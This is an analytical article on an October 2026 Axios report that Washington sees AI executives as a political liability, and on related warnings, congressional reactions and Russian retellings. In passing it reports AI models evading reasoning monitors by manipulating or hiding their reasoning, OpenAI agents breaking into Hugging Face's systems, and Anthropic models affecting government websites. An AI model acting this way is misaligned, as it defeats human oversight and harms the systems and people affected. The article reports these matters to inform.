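# The October 2026 Axios report that Washington officials see AI leaders as a political liability

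## What Axios reported and how it was retold abroad

On Saturday 24 October 2026 the American news site Axios reported that members of Congress and White House advisers were losing patience with the leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Maria Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, wrote that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". In Curi's account, they kept warning of disaster when they should have been persuading Americans that AI would benefit them, and they often mixed promises of prosperity with predictions of doom. Most of the complaints concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. By the next morning the story was circulating in Russian, with the named critics left out and "monumental" changed to "colossal".

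### The companies and the political setting

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few firms can build. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. People who worry about it often give a personal estimate of its probability, called their p(doom).

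Amodei was the more prominent of the two men that autumn. *The face of AI* (Allen, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Axios AM, ran a profile of him by Ben Berkowitz on 28 September. Berkowitz wrote that over one weekend Amodei had gone from the target of a smear campaign by Trump's movement to the butt of a "Saturday Night Live" sketch to a guest at a private White House dinner. He described Amodei as a physicist by training with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and in which many people rank AI among the gravest dangers. Berkowitz also wrote, in a remark relevant to Curi's article a month later, that despite the trouble his plain speaking caused, Amodei had "remained consistent in his positions for years".

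Donald Trump's White House had been friendly to the AI industry for almost two years, but Congress was about to change. The midterm elections, which fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, fell on 3 November, ten days after the article. At the start of October, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Two days before the vote, Allen (2026) still expected in *Post-election AI blitz* that the Democrats would take the House and that the companies would face harsher treatment in Washington.

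Meanwhile, little legislation was on the way. *Johnson's mega-meeting* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted the companies to work out their own guardrails and refused to call the House back into session. The report appeared on the eve of a summit on 29 September between Trump, Johnson and the technology chiefs. Executives were asking for rules that the people in power were in no hurry to write. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already covered this mismatch in mid-September, after a run of public warnings from researchers and executives. Axios had summed up those warnings in the title of *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

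Both companies were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The business newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* reported that a draft of Anthropic's registration filing leaked in the week before Curi's article (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). The planned offerings raised the stakes of what the companies said about danger, because investors were listening as well as voters and regulators.

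### The claims in the article

Curi opened by writing that Washington has always found Silicon Valley strange, but that today's AI leaders are a liability. Even officials who favor AI, Curi wrote, wish these leaders would "shut up and just build their products" safely. Curi argued that they have turned a complicated regulatory debate into a "moral panic" by putting "digital sentience and global catastrophe" at the center of the conversation. The mention of sentience probably refers to Amodei, who had said earlier in the year that he could not rule out that Claude is conscious.

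Lawmakers also told Axios that AI executives swing between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same public appearance, and that this adds to political instability when the public backlash is already strong. Curi gave no example of such an appearance. The complaint is also somewhat at odds with the preceding paragraph, which describes industry leaders as "constantly warning" of existential dangers instead of making the case for AI. An executive can hold both views without contradiction, since a technology powerful enough to make everyone rich might also be powerful enough to do great harm. If Berkowitz is right that Amodei has been consistent, then in his case, at least, the complaint is more about how voters react to the message than about any change of mind.

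Curi wrote that both companies habitually publish bad news on Friday nights and important blog posts at weekends. Regulators wonder whether this is a deliberate attempt to correct damaging stories quietly before the IPOs, or the work of inexperienced teams who do not know how to handle Washington. Earlier Axios reporting makes the second explanation hard to believe. In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described the people behind the companies' policy proposals as experienced in politics. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is a longtime political operative, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, worked at the National Security Council under President Obama.

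Two complaints concern Anthropic alone. Curi wrote that administration officials were "once again disgruntled" with the company, a reference to a quarrel earlier in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that its relationship with the government "ruptured". The new complaint was about disclosure. Amodei attended a late September gathering with Trump but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening.

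The other complaint was about a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices and that leaked in mid-October. The draft included preemption, a provision Anthropic had broadly opposed, under which the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. It also set a harm threshold of 50 deaths, above which an AI risk would count as catastrophic. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-minded AI company. A senior Anthropic official then retreated from parts of the draft, which deepened the distrust, according to Curi.

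Curi gave Anthropic's answers directly after the complaints. The company said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished reviewing the incidents, and that it was working with the administration's Super Intelligence Force on a process for reporting incidents. On deaths as a measure of catastrophe, Curi cited Politico's reporting that landmark laws in California and elsewhere contain similar provisions. The force's name reflects the Trump administration's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term some Republican politicians have adopted. Mok (2026), in *The Tech Bros and the Pols*, calls the body the Super Intelligence Task Force and identifies its vice chair as Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

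Curi wrote less about OpenAI, but reported that its legislative strategy had "raised eyebrows" in Congress and in the states, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, was developing an investigation of both companies. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company talks with both parties, the administration, statehouses and people around the country about the benefits of AI. Curi countered with a poll in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, and ended by advising chief executives to "do less."

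Allen's newsletter of 1 November reported that OpenAI, by contrast, would start a policy and publicity campaign straight after the election, and that Lehane and his team had been stockpiling policy proposals since August. The plans included renaming data centers "AI compute campuses".

### Who objects to what

Very few people in the article ask the executives to be quiet. The table lists every critic Curi quoted or paraphrased individually.

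| Critic | How the words reached Axios | What the critic objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. John Curtis, Republican, Utah | Told Axios | The industry sells AI badly and is out of touch with ordinary Americans |
| Rep. Ro Khanna, Democrat, California | Told Axios | Executives such as Altman ask the world to accept some harm; billionaires should not decide what is safe |
| Sen. Bernie Moreno, Republican, Ohio | Letter to Amodei, early October | The warnings themselves, which he calls "panic-inducing" |
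| Sen. Chris Murphy, Democrat, Connecticut | Told Axios | Trump's closeness to technology billionaires, the industry's political money, data centers, threats to jobs |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York state assembly | Public comment on a post by Lehane | OpenAI's proposals are vague and aim to stop states from regulating |
| Unnamed administration official | Told Axios | Anthropic was "hiding the ball" about the incidents |
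| Unnamed source citing talks with congressional offices | Told Axios | Weekend announcements that leave everyone angry on Monday |

Only Moreno objects to the warnings themselves, and his words come from a letter he had sent to Amodei weeks earlier. Curtis comes closest to that view, telling Axios that the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. He was criticizing their salesmanship, so a better pitch would presumably satisfy him.

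Khanna objects for nearly the opposite reason. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said, after accusing executives like Altman of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits. He thinks the companies take the danger too lightly, or at least that they should not be the ones to weigh it. A promise from Altman to stop talking about catastrophe would not address that objection.

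Murphy was talking about campaign strategy. He wants his party to make an issue of the AI industry's money in politics, a subject that in the United States quickly leads to super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). For Murphy and other Democrats who see an easy win in the executives' blunders, an unpopular AI industry close to Trump is an opportunity, and the liability falls on Republicans and the White House. Curi reported this partisan angle fairly in a separate paragraph, but it fits poorly under a headline that gives "Washington" one message for AI executives.

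The demand for silence in the headline comes from people whom Curi neither named nor quoted. The opening sentence also attributes the word "liability" partly to unnamed White House advisers, but the only administration official quoted in the article complained that Anthropic was hiding the ball by saying too little. Several of the strongest lines are Axios's own unattributed summary: the "moral panic", the constant warnings, the habit of Friday night news, the growing distrust after the retreat on the bill, and the closing advice to do less.

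None of this makes the claim about the White House implausible. Unnamed sources are common in Washington reporting, and people close to Trump had said much the same on the record. In March David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained on a podcast that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) presented his remark alongside Amodei's predictions of lost office jobs and Altman's forecast that people would one day pay for AI as they pay for a utility. Sacks went further in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he portrayed the alarm over AI as a political ploy by the big companies and suggested that a researcher's much-publicized resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

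Some people in the industry had also criticized the tone. Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, that Lehane asked AI leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric, at a time when some of them faced personal attacks. Curi's article therefore came after other similar complaints. It was new in quoting Democrats alongside Republicans and in reporting October's grievances about the incidents and the bill.

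### Two versions on the same day

Axios revised the article on the morning of 24 October. The first version dates from 09:15 UTC (5:15 a.m. in Washington) and the revision from 13:27 UTC (9:27 a.m.). In both versions, the headline includes a request that executives "please shut up", but several passages in the body differ.

| Passage | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The charge | "a political liability" | "a monumental political liability" |
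| Whose view it is | "sources close to the White House and Congress" | "lawmakers and White House advisers" |
| Who wants the executives to keep quiet | "Lawmakers, hill staffers and Washington insiders in both parties" | "Even pro-AI government officials and lawmakers" |
| The wish | "put a sock in it" | "shut up" |
| The Anthropic official who retreated on the bill | "Head of Public Affairs" | "A top Anthropic public policy official" |
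| Anthropic's view of preemption | Broadly opposed | Opposed unless rigorous federal rules exist |
| Chris Lehane of OpenAI | "chief lobbyist" | "chief global affairs officer" |

Axios said in an editor's note under the revised story that it had updated the story "with more detail on Anthropic's policy views". That explains the change in the preemption row of the table, but not the changes at the top, where the charge became stronger and was attributed to more senior people.

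The change in sourcing matters more than the change in adjective. A "source close to the White House" may be a lobbyist, a former aide or a donor, whereas a White House adviser works for the president or at least counsels him. The word "lawmakers" is easy to justify, because Curi had already quoted interviews with three members of Congress in the first version. The article has no similar support for "White House advisers," since the revision added no quotations. Curi or an editor may simply have described the same people more exactly, which would be an improvement, but readers cannot tell from the article or the editor's note.

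The revision also changed who wanted silence. The dawn version attributed the wish to insiders "in both parties", while the mid-morning version attributed it to officials who like AI. The new claim is more striking but narrower, and it leaves out people like Murphy and Khanna, whose quotations remained in place.

The smaller changes look like corrections. Lehane's new title is the one Axios had used for him in April. "Head of Public Affairs" fits neither Heck, the head of public policy, nor Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Curi probably meant Cimino, who had posted a public defense of the draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) called that defense the closest thing to an official response so far.

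Retellings used the revised wording. The American site Political Wire posted an excerpt at 1:27 pm Washington time, four hours after the revision. *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026), as the post is titled, opens with the sentence about a "monumental" liability. It contains three short passages, two of them from the unattributed part of the story, and mentions none of the politicians named in the story.

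### The Russian retellings

Kommersant, a Moscow business daily, posted the story on its website at 07:07 Moscow time (04:07 UTC) on Sunday 25 October. Its four-paragraph article, *Axios* (2026), ran under a headline about Washington's weariness with apocalyptic forecasts. The article gets the outline of the original report right, but the details it changed all make Washington seem more united and angrier.

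The clearest example is the accusation about the incidents. In Curi's article, an unnamed official accused Anthropic of hiding the ball, and the company answered that it had informed the government when its reviews were done. Kommersant listed Anthropic's "concealment of information" about incidents that affected government sites as a further ground for complaint. It presented the accusation as fact, leaving out both the official and Anthropic's answer.

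Kommersant also attributed Axios's own comments to politicians and officials. Curi had remarked that the executives warn of catastrophe instead of persuading the public, and Kommersant wrote that "politicians complain" about this. It presented Axios's closing advice as the main recommendation of government representatives and quoted it as "do and say less," where Curi had written only "Do less." It turned the single poll into "the latest polls" and accused both companies of making contradictory proposals, a fault Curi had found in Anthropic's lobbying. Murphy had raised the billionaires' closeness to Trump as a Democrat with an election to win. Kommersant listed it among the things that irritate Washington in general, though it added that Democrats use the subject against the White House.

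Russian-language coverage left out every politician Axios named. Without Curtis, Khanna, Murphy and Moreno, its readers cannot tell that the four want different things.

Vesti, the news site of the Russian state broadcaster VGTRK, followed at 13:39 Moscow time with an article that kept close to Kommersant's order and often to its wording (Feshchuk, 2026). It likewise cited Axios and reported the concealment of the incidents as fact, with no reply from Anthropic. White House "advisers" had become "representatives" in Kommersant, and Vesti called them "officials".

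Life.ru's *От процветания до апокалипсиса* ("From prosperity to apocalypse", 2026) has the same time stamp, 13:39, and is the most careful of the three about the accusation that matters most to Anthropic, that it hid information. Life.ru is a popular news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry. Its editors illustrated the story with a picture they made with ChatGPT. The article attributes the accusation to the administration and gives Anthropic's answer that it notified the authorities after its internal reviews. It adds that the administration is said to believe the company hid the information "deliberately". That is a fair reading of "hiding the ball", an idiom that implies intent. But one official used the idiom, and Life.ru attributes the belief to the whole administration.

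All three outlets write that officials regard the AI chiefs' conduct as a «колоссальной политической обузой» (literally "colossal political burden"), in quotation marks as if Axios had said it. Neither English version of the article contains the word "colossal". The Russian almost certainly translates "monumental political liability", which would mean the retellings are based on the revised text. The first version had no such adjective. The translation is a natural one, because the Russian cognate of "monumental" mostly suggests statues and large buildings, and Russian has no single everyday word for "liability" in the political sense.

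Three translators working separately would be unlikely to choose the same three words. Vesti and Life.ru probably took the phrase from Kommersant, which had published six and a half hours earlier, or all three took it from a common source such as a wire report. Life.ru's writer must have had a source other than Kommersant, because Kommersant's text does not mention the September meeting or Anthropic's reply.

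The English wording "colossal political liability" is probably the same phrase translated back into English from Russian. This is an inference, and the word "liability" weakens it, because a literal translator would have written "burden". Whoever restored "liability" either knew the idiom or had seen the original. Axios also distributes its stories through newsletters, sometimes in different words, and an editor there may have written "colossal" independently. The article itself used "monumental", and for its first four hours it had no adjective there.

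## Warnings and promises from AI leaders in autumn 2026

Lawmakers complained that AI leaders talk of prosperity and doom in a single appearance. Curi gave no example, but there are several, including an interview that Sam Altman gave Axios on 2 September with Curi in the room. The complaint is accurate about Altman but weaker as a criticism, because the warning that most alarmed Washington that month came from a low-level researcher who had just quit Anthropic. Chief executives could not have prevented that warning by being more careful about what they said.

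### The warnings from July to September

The warnings began on 28 July, when employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted the tools to exist because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By September roughly 1,400 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

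The day after the petition came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that he wanted government to control the brake so that no single company would decide when to use it.

The most detailed warning was *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on OpenAI's website on 6 September. Pachocki expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement and called for "extreme caution". Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model applies the values it learned in training to new situations, so OpenAI depends on testing and watching its models. Its main method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise.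 They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after about four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers work under, but did not call it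 fake.

Coxon also complained about how executives talk, but his complaint was the reverse of the one Axios reported in October. He wrote that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the hopeful part of their public message is partly an effort to sound reasonable.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that two researchers still at Anthropic backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing such systems, added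 that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that none of this was new. But The Next Web judged that the audience was now larger and the people who agreed were more senior. Coxon's post passed 150 million views.

Amodei published an essay that weekend asking the industry to slow down and suggesting that the biggest companies be allowed to coordinate their pace. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, reported both announcements with open suspicion.

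### Appearances that contained both messages

Altman gave an interview on 2 September at a G20 meeting of technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and Axios published two articles based on it. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the next day, Altman said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on safety would set the pace from then on. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), published four days later, he said that anyone who wants a company can now run one with Astra, as if with "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He described a man who had used an older model to write software for a tiny niche in one industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month.

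So Altman did promote and fear his own technology in one sitting. Some of the contrast comes from Axios's editing, which put most of the alarm in one article and most of the opportunity in the other, though even the alarming article has both. "I don't want to go too doomer here," Altman said in the interview, adding that things had gone better so far than people expected. Onstage with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. He also said OpenAI wanted the whole global economy to succeed and did not want to "suck up all value". This was a deliberate position with its own slogan, which is hard to see as the confusion that lawmakers complained of.

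Rather than alternate between warnings and promises, Pachocki made most of the promises conditional. Near the end, *An Alien Mind* promises new therapies, scientific advances, "broad material abundance", and help with the difficulties of ordinary life. Pachocki was also proud of the health information that ChatGPT already gives. But most of these benefits belong to "future aligned AI", so they depend on solving the problem that takes up the rest of the essay. Pachocki wanted most of OpenAI's attention to go to the next few years.

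The petition also pairs a promise with a warning. Its first sentence reads "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." Amodei signed it, and when reporters asked about Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". Amodei's own September statements emphasized the risks more, although on the television program *Face the Nation* he called for the government and the public to have "a stake" in AI, which might mean a share of the gains. Wimbish and Dayen interpreted this as a call for taxpayers' money.

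The industry could also send both messages on the same day without anyone contradicting themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI presented new products at its developer conference in San Francisco while the White House held its summit on AI. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) covered the two events together.

Axios journalists had been making this criticism themselves for weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column from the week of Coxon's resignation ended with the remark that AI's builders describe the future as "miraculous or apocalyptic — sometimes in the same breath". In October, Curi attributed nearly the same observation to lawmakers, who may well have made it too.

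### Altman's remark about "some bad things"

Khanna's accusation against executives like Altman comes from an interview that Politico published on 4 October. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people "having the agency". Khanna repeated the main clause almost word for word, but left out the part about agency and Altman's surrounding remarks.

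The bad things Altman had in mind were hacks, scams and other misuse. He would not give up AI's benefits for a guarantee against them, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with it. But he would not accept the gravest dangers, such as a serious loss of control to AI. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Altman wanted regulators to identify the "really catastrophic risks" and protect against those, while leaving people free to experiment.

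Altman was also arguing with Anthropic. When Amodei called for a slowdown three weeks earlier, Altman had backed the call the same day, but he told Politico there was "a lot of daylight" between the two of them on regulation. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that one San Francisco lab should hold it and dole out the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules cover only frontier models. By referring to "CEOs like Sam Altman", Khanna therefore presented one side of a dispute between two AI chief executives as the view of them all.

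Headline writers treated the remark more harshly than Khanna did. Stanciuc's headline puts "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, although that phrase does not appear in the sentence quoted underneath. Tangermann (2026) went further, with a headline in which Altman expects everyone to suffer for the sake of AI's "glories".

The context shows that Altman was not calling catastrophe acceptable, but it does much less to address Khanna's objection that billionaires should not decide what is safe. Altman was proposing to accept some harm in exchange for AI's benefits, on behalf of both the people harmed and the people who benefit. These may be different people, since someone who loses savings to an AI-assisted scam does not necessarily gain from the technology. Someone also has to decide which harms count as catastrophic. Altman and Anthropic each have a view on this, but Khanna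 does not want either to have the final say.

### The first reaction in Washington

In September, hardly anyone in Congress asked the AI companies to be quiet. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. The administration was much less receptive.

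| Who | Response in September | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Chris Murphy, Democrat, Connecticut | Described the companies as in a "blind race to build a death machine first" | Axios |
| Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat, California | Pressed his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | Solender |
| Rep. Don Beyer, Democrat, Virginia | Hoped the warnings would show colleagues the need for broad and swift regulation | Axios |
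| Sen. Ted Cruz, Republican, Texas | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed | Axios |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, Vermont | Announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Solender |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, Republican, Florida | Wanted Congress to convene a special session on AI | Solender |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | "We can't pause", because China will not | Axios |
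| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Said it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop" | The Next Web |
| President Donald Trump | Dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" | ABC News |

Sanders also invited senators to a briefing with experts on Wednesday 16 September about what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". House Democrats arranged a private meeting about AI for the day before. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, which Lieu had also suggested privately to the House Democratic leadership. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models that was already before the House.

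The members of Congress in the table disagreed about remedies, but they all took the warnings as a reason for Congress to act. This weakens the idea that Washington had lost patience with the executives for talking about catastrophe. It also complicates the charge in Curi's article that AI leaders created a "moral panic", because politicians who wanted a law found the alarm useful and added to it. Murphy, one of the critics Curi quotes, used the phrase "death machine", which is stronger language than anything Altman used that month.

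Some lawmakers were unimpressed. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Unnamed officials made a similar criticism to Axios in October. The Democrat still wanted a select committee on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who sponsors the kill-switch bill with Lieu, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

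The House had only four days of sessions left before the election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. Many Democrats spoke of it as work for 2027.

Michael's dismissal carries somewhat less weight because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, and he announced in the same week that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company. He did argue that the market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Bessent's argument is more serious because the petitioners start from the same premise, that no country wants to slow down alone. He concluded that nobody can slow down at all, while they conclude that Washington should help build international tools for slowing down together.

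Khanna tried to address the China problem in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 25 September. He asked for an agreement with Beijing that would include a global pause on recursive self-improvement and a separate pause on superintelligence. Both countries would adopt protocols for shutting models down in an emergency, and every AI company would have to audit its models before release. Since neither government trusts the other, Khanna wanted verification technology and an international inspection body, and he compared the plan to Cold War nuclear arms control. His proposal went much further than the petition. A month later Axios quoted him in an article about executives who talk too much about danger, although his own policy only makes sense if the danger is real. Trump showed little interest in such an agreement in his talks with President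 Xi Jinping that week.

### Whether the two messages conflict

*Behind the Curtain* argues that people who are told tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful will ask executives why they are racing to build it. Critics hear hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic staff more shocking than the resignation itself.

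The executives can believe in both the dangers and the benefits of AI without contradicting themselves. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can give most of the remaining 90 percent to great prosperity. Will Yager, an Anthropic employee who signed the petition, compared AI to splitting the atom, and few people think it inconsistent to want nuclear power and fear nuclear war.

The percentages are uncertain, and they do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans. Amodei's 25 percent, which he gave Axios in 2025, was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers much more. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who worries about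 cyberattacks and disinformation, knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Still, the Boeing question matters even if Hubinger's 10 percent is not exact, because a 1 percent risk would be enough to ground an airliner.

The harder charge is that the companies are building what they say they fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard defense in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. A lab that stops alone loses its position, and the race continues without it. Suppose a company's leaders think the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if they stay and 12 percent if they quit and a less careful rival replaces them (these numbers are invented). They can then in good conscience build AI while announcing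 a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

That defense depends entirely on the two-point difference, which nobody can measure and which a company that stands to earn a fortune by staying has a strong incentive to believe in. The Boeing comparison is also more favorable to the companies than it looks, because people can't opt out of the risk from AI the way a nervous passenger can get off a plane.

Pachocki wrote in an essay that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. In the same passage, Pachocki denied that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. These positions are consistent only if competition is pushing OpenAI toward something that Pachocki does not think is right for the field. OpenAI still had some room to slow down, since it paused parts of its frontier development that summer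 after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma should also welcome rules that bind all of them. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who criticized OpenAI's proposals in Curi's article, thinks the AI companies do not. He wrote in September, according to Axios, that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, this is a better example of inconsistency than anything Altman said in Chapel Hill, although a company that wants binding rules could still object to a badly drafted law.

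### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics had a simpler explanation for the mix of warnings and promises, which was that both helped the companies commercially. When Coxon resigned, Axios summarized the critics' argument that Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as the dominant companies. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and rules that only rich firms can afford to follow keep smaller rivals out. Anthropic was weeks away from an IPO that could value it at $2 trillion.

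Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. That defense covers only Coxon, since Hubinger and Marks stayed at the company. But Hubinger's post would have been strange advertising, since it told investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. It also gave Anthropic's enemies a chance to attack the company. David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that the IPO wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

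The timing does not fit the theory well either. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Amodei had been giving Axios similar warnings for years before there was a share price to support.

Axios's editors rejected the hype theory for another reason. They had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who see models before the public does and who sounded "increasingly spooked". The editors wrote that it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", but conceded that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Axios has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which also helps fund its local news. Axios discloses this and says it keeps its editorial independence. Private fear is decent evidence of sincerity, but people who work all day among others with the same fear can still be wrong.

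Wimbish and Dayen had a different suspicion, which could be right even if the warnings were sincere. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' money quickly, and a slowdown would be convenient for them. On this view, Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's IPO proves little about his motives, because a company with worrying finances has its own reasons to stay private. They also argued that letting the biggest firms coordinate their pace would create a cartel, and cited signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up an organization to write their own standards.

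Many of the people who took the danger most seriously shared this worry about self-regulation. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that Democrats and AI safety groups distrusted bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee because the talks might let the industry police itself. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic was among the skeptics. The two companies therefore disagreed about legislation, even if both were using fear to get a law that suited them.

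## Senator Moreno's letter to Anthropic's chief executive

On Monday 5 October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei that he could not understand how a company could warn Americans of extinction and then ask them for money. Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least 1 June, when it announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its registration papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In September, critics had made almost the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic of playing up the danger of AI to raise its share price.

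### The case against Amodei

Moreno's letter relied on statements by Anthropic's own people. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reported that he cited Coxon's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" and Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He also quoted Amodei, who had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", and who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Moreno concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". "SI" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

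These statements do not amount to a company forecast of extinction. Coxon had already left the company. Hubinger introduced his figure with "I personally think", according to The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. Amodei's 25 percent covered more than extinction, although *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) gave his range as 10 to 25 percent and defined it as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

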